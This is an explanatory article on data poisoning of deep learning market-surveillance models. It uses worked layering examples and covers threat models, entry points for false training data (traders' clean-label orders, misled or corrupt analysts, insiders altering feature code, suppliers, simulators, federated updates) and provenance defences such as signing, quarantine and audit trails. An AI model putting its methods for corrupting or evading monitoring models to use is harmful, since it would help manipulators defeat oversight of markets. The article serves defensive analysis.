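# Data poisoning of deep learning surveillance models in financial markets

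## How market surveillance models learn and what data poisoning is

Data poisoning is an attack in which an adversary adds misleading records to a machine learning model's training data, or alters existing records, so that the trained model makes errors the adversary wants. In financial markets, the natural target is the surveillance model, which is trained to score orders, trades or accounts for signs of market manipulation or other misconduct. If a surveillance model learned to treat a trader's manipulation as ordinary business, the trader would no longer need to disguise it. Exchanges and regulators use these models because there are too many orders for people to review. Some of the models use deep learning, the branch of machine learning built on neural networks with many layers.

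It is still unclear how real the danger is, because there appear to be no published poisoning experiments on a working exchange surveillance system. Researchers have poisoned fraud detectors (trained models that score payments or claims for signs of fraud), network intrusion detectors and malware classifiers. Those systems differ from exchange surveillance in who supplies the data and who decides what counts as a bad example, so the findings apply to exchanges only to the extent that the training arrangements are similar.

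### From an order to a verdict

An order book lists the outstanding buy and sell orders for an instrument by price. Suppose a trader wants to sell 500 shares and the order book is the invented one below, with prices in dollars.

| Order | Shares before the false orders | Shares while they stand | Shares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at 20.04 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Sell at 20.03 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
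| Sell at 20.02 (the trader's own) | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Buy at 20.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Buy at 19.99 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| Buy at 19.98 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 |

Selling the 500 shares immediately would get 20.00 each, the best price any buyer offers. The trader instead offers them at 20.02, then enters two buy orders of 6,000 shares each at 19.99 and 19.98, where they are unlikely to be filled. Visible buy orders rise from 3,000 shares to 15,000. Other participants take this as a sign that the price is about to rise, one of them buys the 500 shares at 20.02, and the trader cancels both buy orders. The trader has made two cents a share more than an immediate sale would have, or 10 dollars in all, and an algorithm can repeat the trick all day.

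Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. Layering means doing this at several prices, as here. Sources use the terms differently. *Detecting Financial Market Manipulation with Statistical Physics Tools* (2023) treats layering as the more sophisticated practice, whereas the European regulator ESMA defines the two together. ESMA's definition, quoted in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024), covers multiple orders on one side of the book, often away from the best price, placed in order to trade on the other side.

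The whole episode reaches the surveillance system as six messages: a sell order, two buy orders, a trade and two cancellations. They arrive in a flood. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, was processing over 200 billion market events a day when two of its staff described its system in a podcast, FINRA's *Deep Learning* (2022). Software therefore condenses the messages into features, numbers that a model can take as input. A simple one is the imbalance of the book,

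$$I = \frac{V_{\text{buy}} - V_{\text{sell}}}{V_{\text{buy}} + V_{\text{sell}}},$$

where the two V's are the shares on offer on each side. In the example it stands at 0 before the false orders, rises to 12,000/18,000, or 0.67, and drops to 0.09 after the cancellations. Another useful feature is the share of the trader's volume that ended in cancellation: 12,000 of 12,500 shares, or 96 percent.

A model can also take the order book itself as input. Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, describe each moment by four numbers per price level: the selling price and volume, and the buying price and volume. Five levels make twenty numbers, and a run of consecutive snapshots, together with any hand-made features, makes one input. In the table, the best buying and selling prices and the volumes at those prices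 do not change while the false orders are in place. A detector that received only the top of the book, as Lin and Yang say many earlier ones did, would therefore receive no information about the 12,000 shares.

Say the model returns a score of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold is 0.80. The case becomes an alert, and a human analyst opens it. The case is hard to judge because a market maker (a firm that continuously quotes prices to buyers and sellers) also posts orders at several prices and cancels most of them when the market moves. A manipulator differs from a market maker in intent, which the analyst has to infer because order messages don't record it. The evidence might be, for instance, that an account repeats the same cycle dozens of times and always cancels just after its sale.

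FINRA's analysts and models work from the same charts. C.K. Chow, who led the data scientists, said his team had stopped thinking in rules and started thinking in images. He explained that if a person can see from a chart why some activity is of regulatory interest, the kind of network used for image recognition can learn to detect it. Staff still reviewed all the models' output. When the review supports an alert, FINRA investigates further or, if the matter is outside its jurisdiction, refers it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or another agency, according to *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI*, an October 2025 post by FINRA's chief executive, Cook. Exchanges also pass their findings to the regulator.

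The analyst's verdict can then be recorded as the label on a training example when staff next retrain the model on recent data. Susan Tibbs, who ran FINRA's market manipulation group, described this retraining as a deliberate, manual process. Her staff would review the alerts, discuss them with the data scientists, and propose adding some examples and cutting back others. She did not believe FINRA would ever automate the process. Brokerage firms, exchanges and other regulators also supplied examples, some of which proved to be of little interest when analyzed. A false record could enter the training data at any of these hand-offs.

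The loop also leaves out order sequences that raise no alert, such as one that scores 0.60. No analyst reviews them or records a verdict. If the system labels them all as legitimate, any manipulation it missed becomes an example of legitimate trading at the next retraining. A bank fraud experiment described later centres on this mechanism.

### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

Surveillance models come in two main designs, which depend on their training data in different ways. A classifier learns from labelled cases. In its simplest form it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability that the case is manipulative:

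$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}.$$

Here x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b a constant. A deep network puts many layers of weighted sums in front of the last one, but it trains on the same principle. For every example with label y (1 for manipulative, 0 for legitimate), the training program computes a loss,

$$\ell = -y \ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p),$$

and adjusts the weights to make the average loss smaller. The label settles the direction of the adjustment. Take the layering case above, with p at 0.91. Under the label "manipulative" its loss is 0.09 and the weights barely move. Under the label "legitimate" the same record has a loss of 2.41, and the program pushes the score for such sequences down with about ten times the force, since the pull on the weighted sum is proportional to p − y. One record among millions changes little on its own. But confirmed manipulation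 is rare, so a record that resembles it has few others to outvote it.

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, so it can work mostly without labels. The usual deep learning version is the autoencoder, a network that compresses each input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to reconstruct it. Because the narrow layer can retain only regularities in the data, the network reconstructs common patterns accurately and unusual ones poorly. The reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score.

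In *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, Chen and Hybinette (2026) tested such a detector on options on BANKNIFTY, an Indian share index. Traders had allegedly moved the index by trading aggressively in its member shares, rather than by spoofing, to benefit large options positions. The index mostly rose fast and then reversed. The autoencoder received three features at one-minute intervals: the option's price, its implied volatility (the size of price swings that the option price implies), and how fast its sensitivity to the index was changing. The researchers trained it on 2022 data, set its threshold on 2023 data, and ran it on the 209 trading days of 2024. It flagged 41 days, including all ten that the Indian securities regulator had identified as manipulated. An isolation forest, a simpler kind of anomaly detector,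 found eight of the ten with 31 alerts.

Ten of the 41 alerts were correct, a precision of 24 percent. The low figure reflects a weakness that Chen and Hybinette point out. Detectors of this kind usually learn what is statistically rare, and crashes, option expiries and news events are rare without being manipulative. The design also assumes that the 2022 training data contain no manipulation. The regulator had identified no manipulated days in that year, but some may have gone undetected, and the detector would learn to treat any manipulation in the data as normal trading.

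Lin and Yang combine the two designs. They train a network both to rebuild its input, as an autoencoder does, and to place manipulative sequences close to one another and away from normal ones. The second task needs only a limited set of labelled anomalies. With the best network they tried and one standard anomaly detector on top, recall (the share of manipulative sequences caught) rose from 73 to 95 percent and precision from 24 to 40 percent. These gains are impressive, but the researchers had inserted all of the manipulation themselves, into order books for Cisco, Tesla and Intel from a single day in January 2015, so the percentages measure how well the detector finds spoofing as they imagined it.

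### Why confirmed cases are scarce

Researchers in this field commonly insert the misconduct by hand, which Chen and Hybinette attribute to the shortage of labels that trace back to enforcement. The 2023 statistical physics study also added synthetic spoofing orders to an hour of trading in a cryptocurrency pair. The choice of examples affects detection. *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques* (2024) reports robust detection from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which judges a case by the most similar cases in its training set, but also finds the method sensitive to subtle details of the training data.

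Real labels are rare for several reasons. Manipulators hide what they do, and a few false orders are hard to spot among the constant updates to a busy order book. Proving intent requires an investigation, which takes staff, and a regulator will pursue only some of the cases it suspects. The Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), the French market regulator, supplied data for a doctoral project on detecting layering that was based on six investigation reports (AMF, 2024). FINRA also ran short of labels, although it has far more cases to draw on. Chow listed the scarcity of labels among his three main challenges and said that his team had to find or construct more examples where there were too few.

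Even good labels are less certain than the word "confirmed" implies. Chen and Hybinette take their 18 manipulated days across 2023 and 2024 from an interim order, and their second set, on thinly traded US shares, from allegations in an SEC complaint.

Labels of legitimate trading are even less reliable. Nobody certifies an ordinary trading day as clean, so a "legitimate" label often means only that no one has objected. Chen and Hybinette found that the 31 flagged days missing from the regulator's list closely resembled the listed days in which features drove the alert (a similarity of 0.99 on a scale where 1 is identical). They read this as consistent with an incomplete list, meaning that some of the 31 may have been manipulation nobody charged. That is possible, but a detector with three inputs may also raise false alarms for much the same reasons as true ones, and the similarity figure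 does not show which explanation is right.

Because manipulation is rare, even an accurate model can give analysts mostly false alerts to review. If 100 of ten million order sequences are manipulative, a model that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand legitimate sequences produces about 10,000 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. Surveillance staff therefore have an ongoing reason to retrain the model to produce fewer alerts, and they do this using analysts' verdicts that flagged sequences were legitimate.

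### What exchanges and regulators run

Nasdaq launched a deep learning surveillance tool in October 2019. Vanian (2019), in *A.I. vs. the wolves of Wall Street*, reported that the exchange had trained it on its own order and trade data along with nonpublic information, tested it for a year, and now ran it alongside its conventional systems. Nasdaq's head of machine learning thought it was too early to give a meaningful error rate. According to WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq's Lessons in Machine Learning Yield New Surveillance Tool*, the tool also used transfer learning, in which engineers build new models from older ones, and human-in-the-loop learning, in which people correct the output. Both reports date from the launch, and the system Nasdaq runs in 2026 may be quite different.

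FINRA has given the fullest public account of a production system. By January 2022 it had turned 11 of its rule-based detection patterns into eight deep learning models, which covered most of its market manipulation surveillance. At the same time, it was moving to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database to which firms and exchanges report their trading activity. Early CAT data varied too much for training, so the team trained the models on older data, then moved them to CAT data and retuned them because their outputs had changed. Chow also described a difficulty that bears directly on poisoning. A reviewer can read the rule in a rule-based system and check that the code applies it, but a neural network has no such rule, so reviewers must rely on testing and monitoring to find out whether it works.

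Cook's post describes FINRA's AI in 2025 as "many algorithms" that review hundreds of billions of market events a day, with cross-market surveillance of 35 stock and options exchanges. He does not name the types of model, so it is unclear whether the eight networks from 2022 are still running or have been replaced. Most of the post is about generative AI tools that help staff with regulatory work, such as an internal chat tool that summarises documents. Cook does not describe these tools as scoring the order flow.

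The AMF has used machine learning in production since 2019, on a surveillance platform it built itself. The AMF (2020) reported that several of its alerts used machine learning, including clustering algorithms, which sort data into similar groups without labels, and that the number of alerts had halved within the part of the system using machine learning. (The AMF's English version omits that limit, so the drop appears to apply to all alerts.) The regulator was then still exploring deep learning for market patterns, looking into whether image recognition could find suspicious configurations. The layering project was also research. In the resulting thesis, *Machine learning approaches for market manipulation detection in surveillance systems*, Zhao found that models built for particular cases beat the existing rule-based algorithms, but that a surveillance system for the whole market would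 first need advances in evaluation and integration.

Germany's regulator, BaFin, began using AI in its alert and market analysis system in 2024, and its president said the results had already become more accurate, according to Reuters' *German financial watchdog* (2025). He was describing his own agency's system in general terms, so his statement is stronger evidence that BaFin uses AI than that the AI performs well.

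Brokerage firms also monitor their customers' trading, but the quality of their decisions about suspicious trades is uneven. FINRA's *Manipulative Trading* lists failings the regulator has found at member firms, including late reviews of surveillance alerts, too few resources and too little training for those reviews, and undocumented findings. The list concerns compliance in general, regardless of the software a firm uses. However, a firm with these failings that trains a model on its reviewers' decisions is using records that may be incomplete or unreliable.

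### Poisoning, evasion and the threat model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the standard vocabulary for attacks on these systems. It divides attacks by when they happen. During training, an adversary can insert or modify some of the training records, which is called data poisoning, or alter the model's parameters directly, which is called model poisoning. After training, an adversary can attempt evasion by shaping an input so that the model misjudges it.

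In the layering case, a trader who makes the false orders smaller until the score falls from 0.91 to 0.75, below the threshold, has evaded the model. The model is unchanged and would still flag the original sequence. Poisoning changes the model itself, so that after the next retraining the original sequence scores 0.75 and the trader can keep using it. Evasion has to succeed with every order sequence, whereas a poisoned model keeps making the error until someone retrains it on better data. But the poisoner must act early and trust that the records will survive review and that the retraining will have the intended effect.

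To say what an attack could achieve, one needs a threat model, a statement of the adversary's goal, knowledge and powers. As to goals, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish an availability breakdown from an integrity violation. Poisoning for availability degrades the model across the board, to the point where its users can no longer rely on it. An integrity violation makes the model produce the particular outputs the adversary wants. Targeted poisoning aims at a few chosen cases, such as one account's layering. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to err only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present, and it requires control over both training records and later inputs. (The taxonomy has a third goal, the theft of private information about the data or the model, which matters here mainly as preparation for an attack.)

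A manipulator may prefer an attack that causes chosen errors to one that causes general damage, because chosen errors can be harder to notice. Suppose a surveillance team tests its model on 10,000 cases and it judges 9,950 correctly. The team would immediately notice an availability attack that cut this to 9,000. A targeted attack that made the model miss five more layering cases would lower accuracy from 99.50 to 99.45 percent, which the team would take for noise.

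In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows little or nothing about the system. Gray-box attacks fall in between; for example, the adversary may know the features but not the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, but many of the black-box evasion attacks they describe let the adversary submit inputs and see the model's outputs. Regulators do not send traders their scores, and silence after a suspicious order may mean a low score, an analyst with a backlog or an investigation in progress.

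An adversary's powers are the things they can change. Any trader controls some of the model's inputs at deployment, namely their own orders, and may also control some training records if those orders later enter the archive. The trader doesn't choose the labels, which the analyst or the system assigns. The taxonomy treats this restriction as a separate category called the label limit. In clean-label poisoning, which works within this limit, every poisoned example carries a label that a reviewer would accept as correct. A corrupt employee would have much wider powers, perhaps over the labels or even the source code. From an experiment that gives the adversary the model's weights and free choice of labels, a bank may learn a good deal about the threat from its own staff but very little about the threat from an outside trader with a brokerage account.

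## Where false training data could enter and what tracking its origin can stop

An adversary could reach a surveillance model's training data by trading, by misleading or bribing the analysts who judge alerts, or by working inside the institution. They could also do so through data or models from suppliers, joint training with other institutions, or the simulated cases an institution creates when it has too few real ones. The access needed varies widely. A trader needs only a brokerage account, whereas tampering with simulated cases usually requires permission to edit the surveillance team's code.

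The basic safeguard is provenance, the record of where each training example and label came from and who changed it. Provenance controls work well against forged and altered records, but much less well against genuine records that someone created to mislead.

### A trader's own orders

Any trader whose orders enter the archive supplies training data. The trader chooses the price, size and timing of those orders and when to cancel them, but doesn't choose the label and can't change other people's orders, the exchange's timestamps or the account code on each message. Every poisoned example has to be a real order, which another participant may fill at a loss to the trader.

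A trader's influence on a surveillance model depends on their share of the relevant training data, which can be much larger than their share of the whole market. The Consolidated Audit Trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). That is about 610 billion events per trading day, so a trader who sends a million messages a day accounts for fewer than two in every million. But if a model for thinly traded stocks learns from 5,000 order sequences in one such stock, and one trader sent 500 of them, that trader supplied 10 percent of the sequences, perhaps enough to shift what an anomaly detector treats as normal.

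The matching control limits how much training data any one customer may contribute. With a limit of 1 percent, the surveillance team would keep about 50 of the 500 sequences, or give all 500 a tenth of their usual weight. But market makers supply a large part of the legitimate data in many instruments, so a strict limit would discard much of what the model needs to distinguish market making from layering, which was already the hard case.

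Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) survey attacks on financial AI in *When AI Meets Wall Street* and sort data poisoning by whether the attacker changes labels, changes features or inserts whole records. They rate inserted records as the greatest systemic risk, partly because a few can be enough, and note that the other two kinds require more upstream access to data. This fits an outside trader, who can add orders but cannot edit the archive. However, the evidence for the ranking is thin. By the survey's account, the four studies of inserted records used general image sets, face recognition, artificial points on a plane and a recommender for cloud services, rather than trading or payment data.

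### Analysts' verdicts on alerts

When an analyst closes an alert as legitimate, that decision may become a training label. An outsider can influence the decision without breaking into any computer system. For example, a customer whose orders raised an alert might falsely tell the broker's compliance staff that the orders were part of a hedge. If the analyst believes this, the order record remains accurate but its label is wrong. The outsider needs only a believable story and a reviewer with little time, and FINRA's list of failings at its member firms suggests that such reviewers exist. A corrupt analyst can assign false labels directly, but only to the alerts they are given to review.

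FINOS, a foundation that promotes open-source software in finance, includes data poisoning in its catalogue of AI risks for financial firms. The entry's first example is an adversary who marks fraudulent transactions as legitimate. It also describes how fraudsters can mislead models that learn continuously from new data without adequate checks by feeding them false information, with credit scoring and trading models as examples. The entry does not discuss exchange surveillance, where retraining may be slower and more closely supervised, as FINRA's was in 2022.

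Institutions can have a second analyst review the label. If each analyst wrongly clears 10 percent of manipulative cases and their errors are independent, both will clear only 1 percent of those cases. Their errors won't be independent if the second analyst reads the first one's conclusion or hears the same false explanation from the customer. So the second analyst should form a judgment from the order record before opening the file notes.

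Reviewing everything twice would be expensive for a model that produces 10,000 false alerts for every 95 true ones, as in the earlier example. A team could instead recheck a random 20 percent of closed alerts. The probability that a corrupt analyst's k false labels all escape the sample is then

$$P(\text{no false label sampled}) = 0.8^{k}.$$

If a second reviewer checks a random 20 percent of labels and recognises every false one, a single false label has an 80 percent chance of escaping, and ten have an 11 percent chance of all escaping. The assumption that the reviewer recognises every false label is optimistic. Random checks are therefore better at detecting a campaign of false labelling than a single label falsified as a favour. The team can improve the odds of detection by sampling more heavily from alerts that the model scored highly and an analyst closed quickly.

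A simpler precaution is to stop treating every closed alert as an example of legitimate trading. Analysts often close an alert only because they lack enough evidence of intent. If the case system records "not proven" separately, the team can leave those cases out of training. This reduces the training data, but a manipulator who wants their trading included as legitimate then has to persuade the analyst that it was innocent, which is harder than leaving their intent in doubt.

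### Insiders

People with write access to the data store can do far more to the training data than a trader or an analyst. They can change labels, edit features, add records that no exchange produced, or delete the few confirmed cases of a particular kind of manipulation. Deletion is easy to overlook because the remaining records are all genuine. Deleting eight of 20 confirmed layering cases, for example, would remove 40 percent of the model's examples of layering.

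An insider with access to the feature code could corrupt the training data without changing any records. Suppose the insider changed the code to measure the imbalance of the order book only at the best prices. The measured imbalance in the layering example would then stay at 0 throughout, and every similar episode in the archive would lose the same signal at the next training run. The team therefore needs to track the code that turns orders into features as carefully as it tracks the orders.

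Gary Yiu, head of IT audit at Bank of China (Hong Kong), argued in WatersTechnology's *Data Poisoning* that bank executives need to monitor the people who build models, because "malicious users can inject false training data". This was a general warning rather than a report of an incident. Banks were only slowly adopting machine learning in their front-end operations when the article appeared.

Institutions mostly counter this threat by separating duties. People who label cases should not be able to edit the archive, and engineers who change the feature code should not be able to approve their own changes. Someone outside the team should hold the access logs, since an administrator who can alter both the data and the logs can remove the evidence of tampering.

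### Suppliers and simulators

Surveillance models use other data as well as orders. A model may take in news, to help it recognise price jumps with ordinary causes, or reference data such as the date of a share split. An adversary who compromises such a feed can alter this context but not the orders themselves. For example, inserting false news items into an archive could make past manipulation look like a reaction to events. FINOS lists market data, credit references and anti-money-laundering watchlists among the outside sources through which poisoned data could enter a financial firm.

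The best evidence on feeds in the survey by Zeng and colleagues concerns forecasting, not surveillance. In 2016, Alfeld and colleagues showed that small changes to a series of natural gas prices could produce large spikes or dips in a model's forecast, because each forecast became an input to the next. The model was fixed, however, and the adversary knew its formula. Although the survey classes the study as poisoning, it is closer to evasion, because the adversary altered the values the model started from, not the data it had learned from. The study shows that an adversary can attack a model through a numerical feed, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a detector trains on corrupted data.

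The natural control is to compare feeds, because a false price in one should not match the others. The SEC's concept release describes several overlapping sources available to US regulators, including exchanges' own order book feeds, proprietary feeds and the public consolidated feeds, which carry the best prices and completed trades. News archives are harder to check this way because many outlets may copy one false story.

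Suppliers also sell complete models, or pre-trained ones that the buyer adapts. To poison one of these, an adversary needs access to the supplier's training process, and can then affect every customer at once. The adversary can change what the model has learned, including by planting a backdoor, but cannot control what each buyer adds in later training. Nasdaq's 2019 tool used transfer learning, which can also pass errors within a single institution, from an older model to a new one built on it.

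A buyer often cannot inspect the supplier's training data. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a product it buys. It recommends that banks still try to understand the model's design and development data, validate the product and monitor its results. Validating a surveillance model would mean testing it on confirmed cases that the supplier has never seen. These tests can reveal a general weakness in detecting layering, but will probably miss a backdoor if its trigger is absent from the test cases.

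False data can also enter through simulated cases, which make up for the shortage of real ones. To poison them directly, an adversary must change the simulator or its settings. Outsiders would find it hard to get that access, but the effect can be large because one altered setting might shape 10,000 examples. If the simulator never placed false orders more than two price levels from the best price, for instance, the training data would contain no simulated examples of layering further out. A mistake in the simulator or its settings could have the same effect.

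Engineers often fit a simulator's background trading to real orders, so the trader's misleading orders could influence the simulation as well as the archive. The team should record which real data it used for the fitting, keep each version of the simulator, and label every simulated case as simulated. It also needs a set of real confirmed cases that it never uses for training, to check whether a model that detects simulated layering also detects real layering.

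### Models that several institutions train together

In federated learning, several institutions train one model without sharing their records. A central server sends out the current model, each member trains it on local data, and each returns only the resulting changes to the model's weights. The server averages these updates and sends out the new model. For n members with updates Δ₁ to Δₙ, one round is

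$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i.$$

Zeng and colleagues describe federated learning as typically used for fraud detection, anti-money-laundering and credit scoring, where privacy rules keep banks from pooling customer data. The same rules prevent the server from inspecting the data behind a member's update to the shared model. A corrupt member can therefore poison its own records, or it can send an update that isn't based on any data, which is called model poisoning. An outsider who has misled one member's analysts into applying false labels could also affect the shared model, and the other members could not find those labels.

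If nine of ten banks return +0.10 for a single weight and the tenth returns −1.00, the average is −0.01, so the tenth bank has cancelled what the others learned. The server can resist this with a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging and here gives 0.10.

But honest banks have different customers, so they return different updates. Suppose the nine honest values run from 0.02 to 0.18 in steps of 0.02, giving a trimmed mean of 0.10. If the corrupt bank submits 0.03, which is inside the honest range, the trimmed mean falls to about 0.091. The bank can do the same in every round. Zeng and colleagues report published attacks of this general sort, in which updates imitate the statistics of honest ones and cause the model to drift over many rounds.

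Some federated systems also encrypt the updates so that the server can recover only their sum. This protects the privacy of the members' customers, but it rules out an ordinary trimmed mean, since the server cannot read individual values to decide which to discard. The remaining controls lie with the members, who can agree to audit one another's data handling, keep provenance records, and test each new model on their own confirmed cases before using it.

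Federated learning probably matters less for US exchange surveillance than for bank fraud detection. Exchanges and brokerage firms already report their orders to one central database, so regulators can examine trading across markets without training a model across separate institutions.

### How provenance controls work

The layering case from the previous section might produce the following training record. The details are invented.

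| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Six order messages from account A-204, 4 March |
| Feature code | Version 3.2 |
| Model score at the time | 0.91 |
| Label | Legitimate |
| Labelled by | Analyst 17, 6 March, after the customer claimed a hedge |
| Second reviewer | None |
| First used in | Dataset version 14, 1 April |

An investigator could start with the conflict between the high score and the label, or with the customer's statement, which the label depends on and nobody checked. Without these details, the training set would contain only the features and a label of 0, and the record would look like any other legitimate case.

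**Signing and versioning.** Once the team approves a dataset, software computes its hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint of the file. With a sound hash function, changing even one label produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second dataset with the same one. An authorised person then signs the hash with a private cryptographic key. Before training starts, the training program recomputes the hash and verifies the signature:

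$$\text{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}},\ H(D),\ s\big) = \text{true}.$$

Here D is the dataset, H(D) is its hash and s is the signature. If an insider changes the label of one case after approval, verification fails and the program does not train the model. The team can then compare the altered file with the stored version to find the change. The team also needs to sign the feature code and the starting model, or an insider could tamper with those instead.

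The signature proves only that the data have not changed since approval. If analyst 17 mislabels the case on 6 March and a manager signs the dataset on 1 April, the signature will be valid even though the dataset includes the false label.

An access log records who read or changed each item, and when. It is useful before the data are approved, when a signature can't yet protect them because they are still changing. Analysts change labels as part of their job, so the log will contain thousands of permitted changes, and someone has to look for odd ones. A sensible search would look for analysts who clear one customer's alerts unusually often, changes made shortly before a training run, and bulk deletions.

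The team can hold new records in quarantine for, say, 90 days before training the model on them. If a complaint, a correction or the opening of an investigation casts doubt on some records in that time, the team can leave them out. But the model's newest training data are then always three months old, so it may raise false alerts when markets change or miss a new form of manipulation. The delay also doesn't stop false records that no one questions within 90 days, and a manipulation inquiry can take years.

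If a team keeps each dataset with the model trained on it, it can roll back to a model trained before false data entered. Suppose investigators discover in September that account A-204 has been misleading the model since March. Dataset version 14 was the first to contain the account's records, so the team can immediately put the model trained on version 13 back into service. It then removes the account's records from the data and retrains.

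Removing those records may not be enough, because the poisoned models scored millions of order sequences between April and September. If the system labelled every sequence without an alert as legitimate, it copied the models' errors into later datasets, under the codes of accounts that had nothing to do with the attack. The team then has to withdraw those automatic labels, rescore the affected months with a clean model, and find any simulators or newer models that depended on the bad data. It can do this only if the provenance record links each dataset to the data, code and models that went into it.

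### What order audit trails already record

Regulators require much of the data needed to trace where trading records came from. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) collects reports from brokerage firms and exchanges on an order's origin, its routing, and any change, cancellation or trade. Each firm or exchange that handles the order gives it an identifier, and the system links these identifiers to trace the order from start to finish. An invented order would be hard to insert, since the broker's report of sending it should match an exchange's report of receiving it. This check is weaker for orders that a broker handles internally, because no exchange has a matching record.

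The older US system, electronic blue sheets, would be of little use for this purpose because, as the SEC notes, it contains only completed trades. Of the six messages in the layering example, it would show the sale of 500 shares but omit the two false buy orders and their cancellations. Regulators use the CAT to investigate layering and spoofing because it also contains orders and cancellations.

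The CAT can also show how much of the training data comes from one customer. It no longer holds customers' names and addresses, under an amendment the SEC approved in January 2026. But regulators with a specific regulatory purpose can still generate a code that identifies the same customer across brokers, accounts and markets, and then request the name from the brokerage firm. If a customer sends 100 order sequences in a stock through each of three brokers, each broker sees 100 while the regulator can see all 300. A limit per customer therefore works better when the regulator applies it than when a broker does. It is unclear whether routine screening of training data would count as a specific regulatory purpose.

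A surveillance team that discovers a four-year-old poisoned example may also find that the original orders are no longer in the CAT. Deleting older data was one of the cost-saving measures the SEC approved in March 2026, as Markets Media reported in *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026). The CAT's 2025 budget was more than $248 million, compared with the $55.8 million a year that the SEC had estimated in 2016. A team that wants to trace old examples needs to keep its own copies of the records.

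On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking control of the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations that now run it under Rule 613. The proposed replacement, Rule 17a-26, would have exchanges and brokerage firms send substantially the same information directly to the SEC or a body it chooses (SEC, 2026). The comment period runs until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The existing reporting duties remain in force until the SEC adopts a final rule.

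National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* says that firms would have to keep their own records of their reports for at least three years and correct errors in earlier reports under written procedures that they review each year. A record could therefore change legitimately after a model has trained on it, so a dataset needs to identify which version of each report it contains. A dishonest employee at a brokerage firm might also try to pass off a false change as a correction, so a surveillance team should treat late corrections as new data and hold them back for a while.

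In the European Union, trading venues keep the order records. Article 25 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation, which has applied since January 2018, requires a venue's operator to keep data on all orders for at least five years and make them available to the national regulator. The detailed standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/580, covers new orders, changes, cancellations and trades, with codes for the client and for the person or algorithm behind the investment decision. The EU records are kept longer than the CAT's and identify clients more directly. But each venue keeps its own records, so a national regulator must combine them to follow a trader who operates on several venues.

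### A genuine order that passes every check

An adversary may also try to poison the model without forging any data. For example, a trader with a properly identified account places real orders in patterns that look somewhat like layering, then cancels them without making any trade that would profit from the effect on the price. Some of these sequences raise alerts, but analysts find no gain and no victim, and reasonably label them legitimate. The trader wants the model to learn from these labels that such patterns are harmless, so that it misses them later when the trader uses them for profit.

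When a trader places real orders to corrupt a surveillance model's training data, a form of clean-label poisoning, the records pass every provenance check. The broker's report matches the exchange's, the account belongs to a real customer, and the access logs show no tampering. A second reviewer who looks at the same evidence agrees with the first, and the manager signs the dataset with a valid signature. Only the trader's purpose is wrong, and audit trails don't record purpose. An honest market maker could produce very similar records.

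A quarantine period helps only if the trader starts manipulating before it ends. A patient trader can wait for the next retraining, but would struggle to know whether the orders had worked without access to the model's scores.

Tracking the data's origin can still expose the trader. Because every record carries a customer code, the surveillance team can check which customers supply most of the legitimate cases that resemble manipulation. If 300 of 3,000 such cases come from one customer who isn't a market maker, the team has good reason to look more closely at that customer and give its cases less weight in training. Once investigators suspect the trader, the audit trail can help them find and remove the related examples. Data that identify customers also make prosecution possible. The SEC has cited CAT data in a case over an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (trading ahead of orders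 one knows are coming), according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*.

These measures depend on one person's orders all carrying the same code. Several people acting together, or companies with hidden owners, would appear as separate customers, each with an unremarkable share. Investigators may eventually connect them through bank transfers or messages, but those records are not available during training. To catch poisoned examples before training, a team must screen their content statistically as well as track their origin.

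### Official guidance in late 2026

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators replaced the supervisory guidance most relevant to banks, which covered model risk and dated from 2011. The new text defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This includes deep learning fraud detectors and the surveillance models a bank uses on its customers' trading. The guidance covers conventional AI of this kind but excludes generative AI, agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and simple rule-based software. A bank that replaces fixed alert rules with a neural network would therefore bring its surveillance within scope.

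The earlier definition was broader because it did not require a "quantitative method, system, or approach" to be "complex", as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. The regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the guidance applied to anti-money-laundering models. Those models can still meet the general definition, but banks no longer have a separate official text about them.

Parts of the guidance would help against poisoning. It recommends a critical assessment of data quality, independent experts with enough standing to force changes, continued monitoring, and documentation. But it addresses models that are wrong or misused and does not set out a defence against someone who deliberately plants data, so a bank could follow it closely without testing whether a customer's own orders could mislead a model.

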